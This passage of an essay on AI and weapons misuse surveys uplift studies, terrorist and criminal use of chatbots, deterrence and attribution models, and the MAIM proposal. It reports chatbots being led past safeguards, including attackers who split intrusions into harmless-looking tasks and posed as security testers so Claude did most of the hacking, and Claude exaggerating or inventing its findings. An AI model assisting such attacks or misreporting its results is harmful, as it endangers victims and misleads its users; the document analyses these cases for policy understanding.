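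AI helps much more when the whole task can be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

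AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus and scored whether the plan was feasible. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), access to AI multiplied the odds of a feasible plan by 4.7, with a range from 2.8 to 7.9. The probability rises by less than the odds do. If one person in ten could write a feasible plan without AI, about one in three could with it.

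### How strong a barrier is laboratory skill?

Several biologists think governments rely too much on the difficulty of laboratory work to prevent misuse. The know-how this work requires, which people learn by doing and struggle to write down, is usually called tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, cite the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build an explosive.

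A single success is weak evidence of how high the barrier is when nobody knows how many others tried and gave up. The 2025 trial is better evidence because it gives a success rate. Five of the 76 people without AI completed the core tasks in eight weeks, with no training beyond a safety course and an introduction to AI tools, so laboratory inexperience clearly does not stop everyone. But these people had a legal, fully stocked laboratory, and an attacker would have to obtain a laboratory without attracting attention.

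It may also be more important to watch experts than novices. *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI will help experts earlier and that help to experts matters more. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can do some biological design work themselves, which lets more people use design software and lets experts try many more designs. The evidence that agents help novices is still preliminary. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that seven agents could manage the first steps of operating such software, and recommended testing whether they can design anything with it.

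Automation may eventually replace some of the hands-on laboratory work as well. In 2026, scientists in Shanghai described AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents plan molecular biology experiments and run the machines. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with breakdowns. For now, this kind of automation is available to someone inside a well-funded institution, where colleagues may notice misuse.

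### What criminals and terrorists have done with AI

Criminals have used AI most effectively for hacking, where the only physical input is a computer. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then demand money from them. According to AISI's report, the best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025, when one model had also completed a task that normally requires more than ten years' experience. But as of May 2026, criminals' use of AI had not yet significantly disrupted the way cybercrime works, according to the West Point article.

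Terrorists have mostly used AI for propaganda, translation and research. In a few cases, individuals have also discussed plans with a chatbot. Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He and a chatbot he called his girlfriend had discussed a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. More recently, Montreal police arrested a teenager who allegedly used AI in planning a school attack, according to ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*. It is not clear that either person needed the AI.

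These plots involved ordinary weapons, and so did a 2026 test by US federal investigators. Without identifying themselves, the investigators asked Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini for help with a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the power grid. All four chatbots helped, according to *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026). The test shows that safeguards on popular products let harmful plans through, but it can't show that the plans would have worked or that they were better than what a determined person could have found elsewhere. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones, which seems sensible if attackers keep choosing weapons they already understand.

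No major AI-enabled terrorist attack has happened yet. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, examines how one could result from mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. Recording these predictions in advance is useful because almost any explanation will look obvious after an attack, but they don't estimate how likely an attack is.

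### Proliferation by default

Choussat takes little comfort from the small number of attacks so far, and expects "proliferation by default", meaning that dangerous capabilities will spread unless governments act to stop them. Choussat argues that the skills that make a model valuable also make it dangerous. A company may train a model to help medical researchers study viruses, or to find flaws in its customers' software, and create an offensive capability without wanting one. The capability then gets cheaper and spreads through theft, sale or open release.

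The argument applies best to weapons whose main barrier is expertise. Free advice wouldn't make a nuclear weapon cheap, since the builder would still have to enrich uranium and run a large industrial project. Choussat treats biological, chemical and cyber weapons differently, saying that even non-state actors can afford a working laboratory and a starting sample. This is convincing for cyberattacks, but the case for biology depends on AI being able to replace the expertise that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. Trials so far support that much more strongly for planning than for laboratory work.

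In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explores the extreme case by asking what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In this world of "easy nukes", there would be no rare materials for export controls to restrict. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably not survive in its present form, because among billions of people there are always some who would use such a weapon whatever the consequences for themselves. Real nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to make, but this was only luck, since scientists had no way of knowing it when they began their research.

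The "easy nukes" thought experiment separates intent from every other input. If everyone had all the other inputs in the table, the number of attacks would depend only on how many people wanted to carry one out. AI has not made this true of any weapon of mass destruction. It has come closest in hacking, where a single attack usually does much less damage than a nuclear explosion.

### Are willing and competent attackers rare?

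Sceptics reply that the other inputs are still expensive and that few people who could pay for them want to. The West Point article argues that terrorists prefer cheap, reliable and adaptable tools and rarely work at the frontier of knowledge. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s. It may have developed some workable chemical devices, but it never showed a serious ability to use such weapons. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) believe the jihadist movement is now too divided to mount an attack as sophisticated as those of 11 September 2001, though they consider new technology an equally dangerous threat. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

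Few people are both willing and able to carry out a biological attack, because learning to make a biological weapon takes years, and people who spend years studying biology usually acquire careers, colleagues and a reason to care about the future. There are exceptions. In September 2026 Indian investigators charged a Hyderabad doctor and two other men over an alleged plot to poison people in public places with ricin, according to IBTimes UK's *Doctor Charged in ISIS-Linked 'Bio-Terror' Plot To Carry Out Mass Poisoning* (2026).

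*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) cites Holden Karnofsky's point that few people are both able to make a biological weapon and willing to use one, and that AI could give the ability to people who are willing. If a model replaces the years of study needed to make such a weapon, it also removes whatever those years did to make people less likely to attack.

Attackers' preference for simple tools may not protect anyone for long either, since falling costs make difficult tools simple. Mexican cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite. Drones had become cheap and easy to buy and adapt, which are the qualities the sceptics say terrorists look for. The sceptics' argument is stronger for weapons that need a laboratory, because a model can't make it easier to get the equipment, ingredients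 or practice.

### How risk grows with the number of capable actors

Suppose *N* actors could attempt an attack, and each does so in a given year with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none of them tries is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For small *p* this is very close to e^(−*Np*), so

*chance of at least one attempt* ≈ 1 − e^(−*Np*)

The table uses a *p* of 0.001. The last column gives the *p* that would keep the risk at the first row's level.

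| Capable actors (*N*) | Chance of at least one attempt in a year | *p* needed to keep it at 9.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 1 in 100,000 |

When the number of actors capable of an attack rises a hundredfold, each must become a hundred times less likely to attack for the overall risk to stay the same. Governments kept that likelihood low among potential nuclear states by dealing with each one separately, which they can't do with 10,000 unknown people.

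Defences can lower *s*, the probability that an attempted attack succeeds. If each of *N* actors has a yearly probability *p* of attempting an attack, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − e^(−*Nps*). With 10,000 actors and a *p* of 0.001, about ten attempts occur each year, but if only one in a hundred works, the yearly chance of a successful attack is 9.5%. Nonproliferation tries to hold down *N*, and threats of punishment lower *p*. Kempkey and colleagues use a similar breakdown, in which expected harm is the rate of attempts times the success rate times the severity. They think AI help with planning will probably raise the first two, but they are less sure about severity because the physical barriers remain.

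The *p* of 0.001 is only an illustration, and the true figure may be far lower for the worst attacks. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey, before learning the results of the 2025 trial, gave a median chance of 0.3% that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. If 10,000 people were capable of causing one, that would give each of them about a one in three million chance of trying and succeeding that year. A quarter of the forecasters put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

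After seeing the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate to 0.2%. They also gave estimates for hypothetical results of a later trial. The median rose to 0.7% if 25% of novices with AI and 5% of those without it completed the core tasks, and to 1.3% if half the participants succeeded. Both estimates roughly fit a model in which a third of the outbreak risk grows in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays fixed. The forecasters apparently saw laboratory skill as a real barrier, but not as the main thing preventing a disaster.

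The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* were much more pessimistic. They estimated a more than 10% chance that weapons and cyberattacks involving AI would cause a catastrophe within five years, even with practical safety measures. A 0.3% yearly risk adds up to only 1.5% over five years. But the two surveys asked about different things. The experts' estimate covered every kind of weapon and cyberattack, by states as well as small groups, and financial losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe.

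### What the independence assumption hides

The formula gives every actor the same probability of attacking, but real actors differ. If actor *i* has its own probability *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one attempt depends on the sum of these probabilities. If ten thousand people have the capability, but 9,990 would never attack and the other ten each have a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one attempt is about the same 9.5% as for the hundred actors in the first row. Thousands more peaceful users would therefore add almost no risk. The risk depends on how many dangerous people gain the capability, and if Karnofsky's argument is right, later users could be more dangerous on average than the experts who had it before them.

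A war, a new ideology or the release of a powerful model could also make many actors more likely to attack at the same time. Suppose there are 1,000 capable actors, each with a 0.1% chance of attempting an attack in any year. The expected number of attempts is one a year. That average stays the same if half of all years are calm, with no attempts, and each actor's chance rises to 0.2% in the other half. But the chance of at least one attempt in a year falls from 63% to 43%, while the chance of three or more doubles from 8% to 16%. Police forces and hospitals that could cope with one attack at a time might not cope with three.

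Success may be linked in the same way. Attackers who use the same model will tend to get the same bad advice and fail at the same stage, as many participants in the 2025 trial did. When a better model corrects that advice, *s* rises for all of them at once, so a long run of failed attacks would be less reassuring than it looks.

The first successful attack would probably change the numbers too. Other people might copy it, which would raise *p*, just as the cartels' drone attacks multiplied after the first few. Governments would respond by watching suspects more closely and restricting materials and new models.

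## Deterring attackers who are hard to identify or punish

Even when governments can't identify potential attackers in advance, they can threaten to punish anyone who attacks. A simpler version of the earlier inequality shows when this threat works. Let *q* be the chance of correct attribution, *r* the chance that punishment then follows, *L* the attacker's loss if it does, and *B* the net gain from attacking. (Here *r* no longer means the chance of punishment after holding back, which this version leaves out.) Punishment deters when

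*q* × *r* × *L* > *B*

Suppose an attacker would gain 20 from an attack and lose 100 if punished, and punishment follows half of all correct attributions. If *q* is the probability of correct attribution, the expected loss is 50*q*. Deterrence requires this to exceed 20, so *q* must be above 0.4. The table changes one number at a time.

| Case | *B* | *L* | *r* | Attribution needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
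| Starting point | 20 | 100 | 0.5 | *q* above 0.4 |
| Cheaper tools raise the net gain | 30 | 100 | 0.5 | *q* above 0.6 |
| The attacker has little to lose | 20 | 30 | 0.5 | None is enough, since even *q* = 1 gives only 15 |
| The attacker is a ruler who would lose power | 20 | 1,000 | 0.5 | *q* above 0.04 |

Falling costs raise the standard that investigators must meet to deter attacks, so investigators who are only as good as before may fall short. Better investigation would not help deter attackers who have little to lose from being punished.

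Investigators can also identify attackers without making the threat of punishment more frightening. The National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024) reports that in March 2022 the US Justice Department unsealed charges against four Russian officials accused of hacking the operator of a nuclear plant in Kansas. Officials who stay in Russia have little to fear from an American court. A lone hacker who has a job and a family and lives within reach of the victim's police has much more to lose, and so is sometimes easier to deter than a government employee.

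### How one aggressive attacker emboldens others

That calculation treats each attacker separately. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that doubt about the culprit makes attackers' decisions depend on one another. Its model has one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees a signal, which represents everything it can learn about the source of an attack, such as server locations or the style of the malicious code. It gains by retaliating against the guilty party and loses by retaliating against an innocent one.

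The defender can make three kinds of mistake:

- It can raise a false alarm. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate one.
- It can fail to detect an attack. While the Stuxnet computer worm was damaging Iran's centrifuges, Iranian officials blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by their own people.
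- It can blame the wrong party. In 1998 US investigators first attributed intrusions into military computers to Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

A potential attacker strikes if

*x* > Σ [*π*₁(*s*) − *π*₀(*s*)] × *ρ*(*s*)

Here *x* is the gain from attacking divided by the damage that retaliation would do, or *B*/*L* in the simpler condition. *π*₁(*s*) is the chance of signal *s* if this actor attacks, *π*₀(*s*) is the chance of the same signal if nobody attacks, and *ρ*(*s*) is the chance that the defender retaliates against this actor after seeing *s*. The sum over all signals is how much attacking raises this actor's chance of facing retaliation.

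A defender's willingness to retaliate depends partly on who usually attacks. Suppose two groups attack equally often and leave identical traces. After each attack, the defender considers each group 50% likely to be guilty. If the first group starts attacking four times as often, the likelihood that it is guilty rises to 80%, and the second group's falls to 20%. A defender who would have retaliated against the second group at 50% may not at 20%. Attacking is then less risky for the second group, so it attacks more often too.

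In the model, this process settles at a single level of attacks, because suspicion depends on how often each group attacks relative to the other. If both double their attacks, each is as suspect as before and faces at least as much retaliation.

A government therefore can't safely concentrate on its worst enemies. If the United States always blames Russia and China first, Wolitzky told MIT News, it gives North Korea and Iran "impunity to engage in cyberattacks". Attackers also exploit each other's reputations. According to US officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, the best actors to imitate are those that attack often and are easy to identify, because evidence pointing to them is so convincing.

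Baliga and colleagues model a fixed list of suspects, but the same logic suggests that states can become harder to deter when an attack becomes cheap enough for individuals who were not on the list. Suppose only one state can carry out a certain kind of attack, and it does so once a year. Then a thousand individuals gain the ability, and each has a one in a thousand chance of using it in a given year. Together they add about one attack a year, so if their attacks leave the same traces as the state's, the probability that the state was responsible for any given attack falls from 100% to about 50%.

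### When better evidence backfires

More evidence usually helps the defender. In the model, attacks always become less frequent when the defender has fewer false alarms, or when it detects attacks it used to miss and can tell who was responsible. But attacks can also become less frequent when the defender stops detecting those it can't attribute. For example, after the mistake of 1998, US officials had reason to distrust evidence against Iraq. They could have deterred Iraq more easily if they had been unable to detect attacks by independent hackers.

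Better detection can backfire if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which Israel and Saudi Arabia might each attack Iran. Iran learns to detect Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but many of them look like Saudi attacks. Iran can no longer trust signs of a Saudi attack, so it stops retaliating after them, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. Some of those additional attacks look Israeli, which makes signs of an Israeli attack less reliable too. In the end Iran never retaliates, and Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever they can. Automated network monitoring could have a similar effect if it finds many more intrusions without showing who was behind them.

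A second example shows that greater certainty can also backfire. In it, the United States receives a suspicious signal from North Korean servers three-quarters of the time when North Korea attacks and a quarter of the time when it doesn't. North Korea would gain a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation, and the United States is willing to retaliate if it is at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked. North Korea then attacks a quarter of the time, and the United States retaliates after two-thirds of the suspicious signals. Attacking raises North Korea's risk of retaliation by (3/4 − 1/4) × 2/3, or one third, which cancels the gain.

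Now US analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of the attacks. When the code is missing, they suspect a false alarm. The United States always retaliates when it finds the code, but it retaliates after only a third of the other suspicious signals. North Korea's attack rate rises from a quarter to a third.

Both results assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. A secret improvement in that evidence can only help the defender. Even a public improvement makes retaliation more accurate for any given level of attacks, so the defender may gain overall.

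A defender can do better by committing to a policy in advance. In another example, a defender that decides case by case retaliates half the time, whether the signal is weak or strong. If it commits in advance, it ignores the weak signal, retaliates three-quarters of the time after the strong one, and suffers fewer attacks. This counts against a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory, because a server's location is a weak signal.

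In the model, adding a more destructive option for retaliation always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because a defender who is unsure of the culprit will be tempted to use the milder option. The model leaves out the wider dangers of making it normal to threaten nuclear strikes over computer intrusions, so this result is a poor argument for such threats.

### How hard is attribution in cyberspace?

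William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2010 that a missile "comes with a return address" and a computer virus generally doesn't. Many officials concluded that punishment could not deter cyberattacks. The most advanced states can now usually identify the machines behind an intrusion, but they still find it hard to establish which person or government was using them.

Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* describes attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty rather than a technical problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. The uncertainty is about how the intrusion worked (the tactical level), what kind of campaign it belonged to (the operational level), and who ordered it and why (the strategic level). Rid and Buchanan write that attribution "is what states make of it". A government that cares enough can draw on spies, intercepted messages and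 knowledge of its rivals' aims as well as forensic evidence.

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argues that governments' frequent failure to deter small intrusions is weak evidence about large ones, because a victim will work much harder to identify and punish the attacker after a serious attack. Joseph Nye, known for his work on power in international relations, stresses that states have reasons for restraint besides fear of punishment. A government whose economy depends on its target may hold back even if it could hide its role.

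These arguments are convincing for a major attack by a state, but less so when there are many attackers with cheap tools. An intelligence agency can assign hundreds of people to one catastrophe but not to each of a thousand thefts, and a criminal gang or a lone hacker may have no economic ties to protect.

A government also has to convince the public, its allies and potential attackers. The public has doubted official findings in several prominent cases, and allies who doubt them may refuse to join in sanctions, which lowers *r*. Potential attackers must believe that the defender can strike back. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) found in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* that a defender with imperfect attribution can sometimes deter an attack by signalling its ability to retaliate, even though the attacker can't check the signal.

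### Could a state secretly give terrorists a nuclear weapon?

One argument for invading Iraq in 2003 was that a hostile state might pass a nuclear weapon to terrorists and escape retaliation by staying anonymous. *The Sham of All Fears* (Lieber and Press, 2013) argues that the state would not stay anonymous. A leader who didn't fear retaliation could attack directly, so using terrorists makes sense only if the victim is unlikely to trace the weapon.

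First, they found that investigators were more likely to identify the group behind a conventional terrorist attack when the attack killed more people. Investigators identified the group in 73% of attacks that killed at least 100 people, and in 36 of 37 attacks that killed ten or more people on the territory of the United States or a major ally.

Second, Lieber and Press considered how investigators would trace the group to its sponsor. A leader would entrust a bomb only to a competent group with which the state had a long relationship. Such groups usually have one known sponsor, or at most a few. In 2013 Pakistan was the only country that both sponsored terrorists and had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, adds that investigators mostly solve terrorist attacks through phone intercepts, informants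 and tips from allies, so they would not depend on matching the bomb's material to a particular reactor or enrichment plant. It urges US officials to stop playing down their ability to find the culprit, because doing so might encourage someone to attempt such an attack.

The result of 36 out of 37 comes from a small sample and is also compatible with a true rate of about 86%. *Article Review 25* (Leah 2013) reports a rate of only 40 to 45% for terrorist attacks of all sizes. Some identifications may also rest on the group's own claim of responsibility, which a group with a secret sponsor might not make. Still, the threat doesn't require near-certainty. If a ruler expects a nuclear attack to end in the regime's destruction, *L* is enormous, and even a modest *q* should be enough to deter the attack.

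Leah finds the argument persuasive but notes that it assumes the material came from a state, not from an individual such as A. Q. Khan. A government might also blame a rogue officer for an attack it had ordered. Press addressed this in the comments on the original post with the example of an adviser who proposes bombing Israel and then claiming that a commander had stolen the weapons. Press argued that no leader who wanted to survive would rely on the victim's mercy. Press accepted that a rogue commander might actually obtain a bomb if a regime collapsed, but considered that a separate danger.

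### Which premises hold for software and biological agents

| Premise | Nuclear weapon | AI model used for hacking | Biological agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a few governments could be the source | True | False once a developer publishes the weights | Doubtful, since many laboratories keep dangerous microbes and some occur in nature |
| The supplier has to trust the user | True | False for a public download | True for a finished weapon, false if the attackers make their own |
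| An attack sets off a huge investigation | True | Only if it does great damage | True, once officials know it was an attack |
| The weapon holds clues to its origin | Partly, in the composition of its material | Few that lead to the user | Partly, in the agent's genes |

The second step of the argument fails for open-weight models. Even if investigators proved which model the attackers had used, that would lead them only to a company that had offered the file to everyone. The first step still holds for the worst attacks, because investigators can look for the attackers themselves. A state that develops a secret hacking tool and gives it to one criminal gang is closer to the nuclear case, because few others could have supplied the tool. But this is true only until similar tools become widely available.

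Biological attacks are harder to attribute. Investigators may first have to establish that an outbreak was deliberate, and by then witnesses and physical evidence may be gone. The 2001 anthrax letters were clearly an attack, but the FBI still spent years pursuing the wrong scientist. It took almost seven years to name the army researcher it held responsible, who died before prosecutors could charge him. Genetic tests linked the spores to a flask in his laboratory, but a scientific panel later concluded that this evidence was not conclusive by itself.

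The FBI could at least concentrate on people who had both the skill and access to the right strain. If AI helps beginners do such work, investigators will be able to rule out fewer suspects for lack of skill. Materials and equipment would then be the more useful leads, because an attacker still has to get them.

### Sponsors, hosts and others with something to lose

An attack often needs several people, and they don't all care about the same things. If *r* is 0.5, no amount of attribution will deter an attacker with a *B* of 20 and an *L* of 30. But the attacker might buy equipment from a dealer who would make a profit of 5 and lose 100 by going to prison. With the same *r*, the threat deters the dealer as long as *q* is above 0.1. Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva argued more broadly in a 2006 article, *Deterring Terrorism*, that governments can deter many people from cooperating with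 the most dangerous groups.

State sponsors are the most obvious targets for deterrence because they have territory and leaders. Since 2006 the United States has promised to hold any state that helps terrorists get or use nuclear weapons "fully accountable", as the Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* recounts. Sponsors try to escape such threats by keeping their distance from the groups they help. The National Academies describe three degrees of involvement, in which a state turns a blind eye to a group, supports it in return for services, or commands it directly. Distance makes denial more plausible but the group harder to control. In June 2023 Russia briefly lost control of the Wagner Group, a private army it had sponsored. When investigators can't prove a link, they can still consider whether a state had reason to use others. *Honing Cyber Attribution* proposes a method for judging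 when a state is likely to have delegated an attack, as a check on purely technical evidence.

Host governments have similar things to lose, but it is less clear what they should be held accountable for. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* notes that the world usually regards states as accountable for what comes from within their borders, with important exceptions. Threats could change a government's decision to shelter a ransomware gang, but a government that failed to notice a few people with a downloaded model may have had no way to stop them. The Wilson Center describes a similar dispute over whether to hold a negligent state such as Pakistan fully accountable if a nuclear weapon leaks. Threatening negligent states encourages them to guard their weapons better, but it may also discourage them from reporting a theft.

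Financiers usually want to keep their money and stay out of prison, so the threat of sanctions and prosecution can deter them from funding an attack. It can also deter suppliers of materials and computing services, who have businesses to protect. The threat of lawsuits or fines can make AI developers more careful too, but for an open-weight model it has to work before release, because nobody can undo the release.

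Threats may not deter a suicide bomber, but the National Academies expect most leaders of terrorist groups to want to survive and to protect their group's image. Many groups might avoid nuclear weapons for fear of losing supporters. Millenarian groups, which believe that a catastrophe will cleanse or transform society, are much harder to deter. Some hope to provoke massive retaliation because they think it will start a wider war. For such a group, *L* may be negative, in which case a stronger threat of retaliation would make an attack more attractive.

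The National Academies are somewhat reassured that independent groups, which are harder to deter than state-sponsored ones, are also less likely to have the materials and skill for a nuclear attack. They warn that this can change as information spreads. AI is likely to lower this barrier first for cyberattacks. An attacker who uses a model to do the work of a skilled team also needs fewer accomplices, so a government has fewer people to threaten.

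### What an AI provider can see

When an attacker rents a closed model, the company running it can have unusually good evidence of what the attacker did. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

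The attackers had built a system that split each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. They told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results.

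Anthropic could see the attackers' work against many victims at once, while each victim could see only what happened on its own network. It could also see the attackers' instructions and when a person stepped in. Requests often came several per second, too fast for a human to be typing them. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. In Baliga and colleagues' model, this is the best kind of improvement, because the company detected attacks and had evidence about the culprit at the same time.

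The case is better evidence that attackers can be detected than that they can be deterred. Anthropic's report doesn't explain how the company linked the group to China, so outsiders can't judge how certain the attribution was. The report describes no arrests or sanctions, and losing an account does little harm to a state-backed group. Anthropic could also see only what the attackers did with Claude, not what they did with other tools.

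### How AI hides attackers

The same campaign mostly used ordinary, freely available security tools instead of custom malware, which can help investigators because its developers tend to reuse code and habits. Skill used to be a clue as well. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains that investigators long took a sophisticated operation as a sign of a state and a crude one as the work of amateurs or petty criminals.

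Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable guide to who is behind it. By then, the methods of the 2025 campaign had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of the system. CyberScoop describes one operation, partly the work of undergraduates at a Chinese university, that produced more than a dozen possible, previously unknown software flaws in a month. A few years ago, investigators might have attributed such output to an intelligence agency.

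Attackers can also use AI to erase or fake the remaining clues. A Russian-speaking espionage actor in the 2026 report used AI agents to rewrite malware whenever security products detected it, which makes it harder to link attacks by comparing their code. Models that can write in many languages and styles should also make it easier to imitate another group, although the main cases of imitation so far predate this technology.

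Even a provider's records may point to the wrong person. Some of the criminals in the report stole a company's key to an AI service and used it to run further attacks for about three weeks, so their requests appeared to come from the company. Resellers can also hide who sent a request. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic found that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek had been secretly forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude.

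But attackers who use AI still make mistakes. One French-speaking criminal exposed a server's address and several passwords. Anthropic linked the Russian-speaking actor to state espionage because the actor's targets and methods matched public reports about the group Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for misuse in hacking, and found that the way users organised AI agents was now a better sign of which users were most dangerous than their technical skill was. AI can also help investigators search the evidence. Anthropic's team used Claude extensively to analyse the 2025 campaign.

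### When the attacker runs the model privately

If the attackers of 2025 had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider would have seen their instructions or linked their targets. Each victim would have had to detect the intrusion itself, and someone would have had to connect the cases afterwards. Renting a cluster of chips to run a large model would still have left payment and account records, but the owner of the chips might not have known what the model was doing.

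Monitoring closed models may therefore drive attackers elsewhere without deterring them. Suppose a closed model offers an attacker a net gain of 30 with a 0.7 chance of attribution, while a slightly weaker open model offers 24 with a 0.3 chance. With *r* at 0.5 and *L* at 100, the expected result is 30 − 35 = −5 with the closed model and 24 − 15 = 9 with the open one. The attacker would avoid the closed model and carry out the attack with the open one.

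The espionage groups and criminals in Anthropic's reports used Claude even though it was monitored, perhaps because it was better or easier to use, or because they expected to get away with it. Open-weight models catch up with a given hacking ability in less than a year, so attackers give up less by switching to them. If they switch, investigators have to rely on what the attackers do outside the model, such as moving stolen data, collecting a ransom or buying laboratory supplies. A lone attacker who wants only to destroy data may do none of these things, leaving the victim to rely on its defences.

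## Deterring states as AI projects get cheaper and harder to see

Unlike a lone attacker with a downloaded model, a state with an advanced AI project needs large data centres, which a rival can find and damage. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on this weakness, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that seemed about to gain an overwhelming lead in AI would have to expect other states to sabotage its project first.

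In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) consider a lead in superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state with sole access to it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might even disarm a nuclear rival.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. MAD threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial because it threatens to wreck a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to US action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that it doesn't depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage gives a state reason for caution even if nobody could prove who was responsible.

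### What states would threaten, and against whom

The threats would be mainly between the United States and China. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of smarter-than-human AI, describes how they would escalate. A state would start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A rival could back down at any step. The last step is deterrence by punishment, because it does damage beyond the AI project itself.

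The clearest trigger in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people. They fear that a recursion could put one state far ahead of the others or produce a system that no state controls.

They also think that most of the conditions for MAIM already exist. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it. The leading AI projects use billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

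Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the MAIM proposal never makes clear whether it predicts or recommends that states sabotage each other's AI projects. A defender of MAIM replied under their article that it does both, arguing that states can already cripple each other's projects and should preserve that ability as technology changes, for example by not hardening their data centres.

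Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have a separate plan for terrorists and other rogue actors, who have no large project to sabotage. It would track chips and secure model weights, and is the nonproliferation plan that Toner criticises. This plan is hard to combine with MAIM, because the lax security that lets a foreign intelligence agency into a laboratory may also let in a criminal group. The defender of MAIM counts the theft of weights as a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between states, but each theft also creates another copy that somebody has to guard.

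### How the target shrinks

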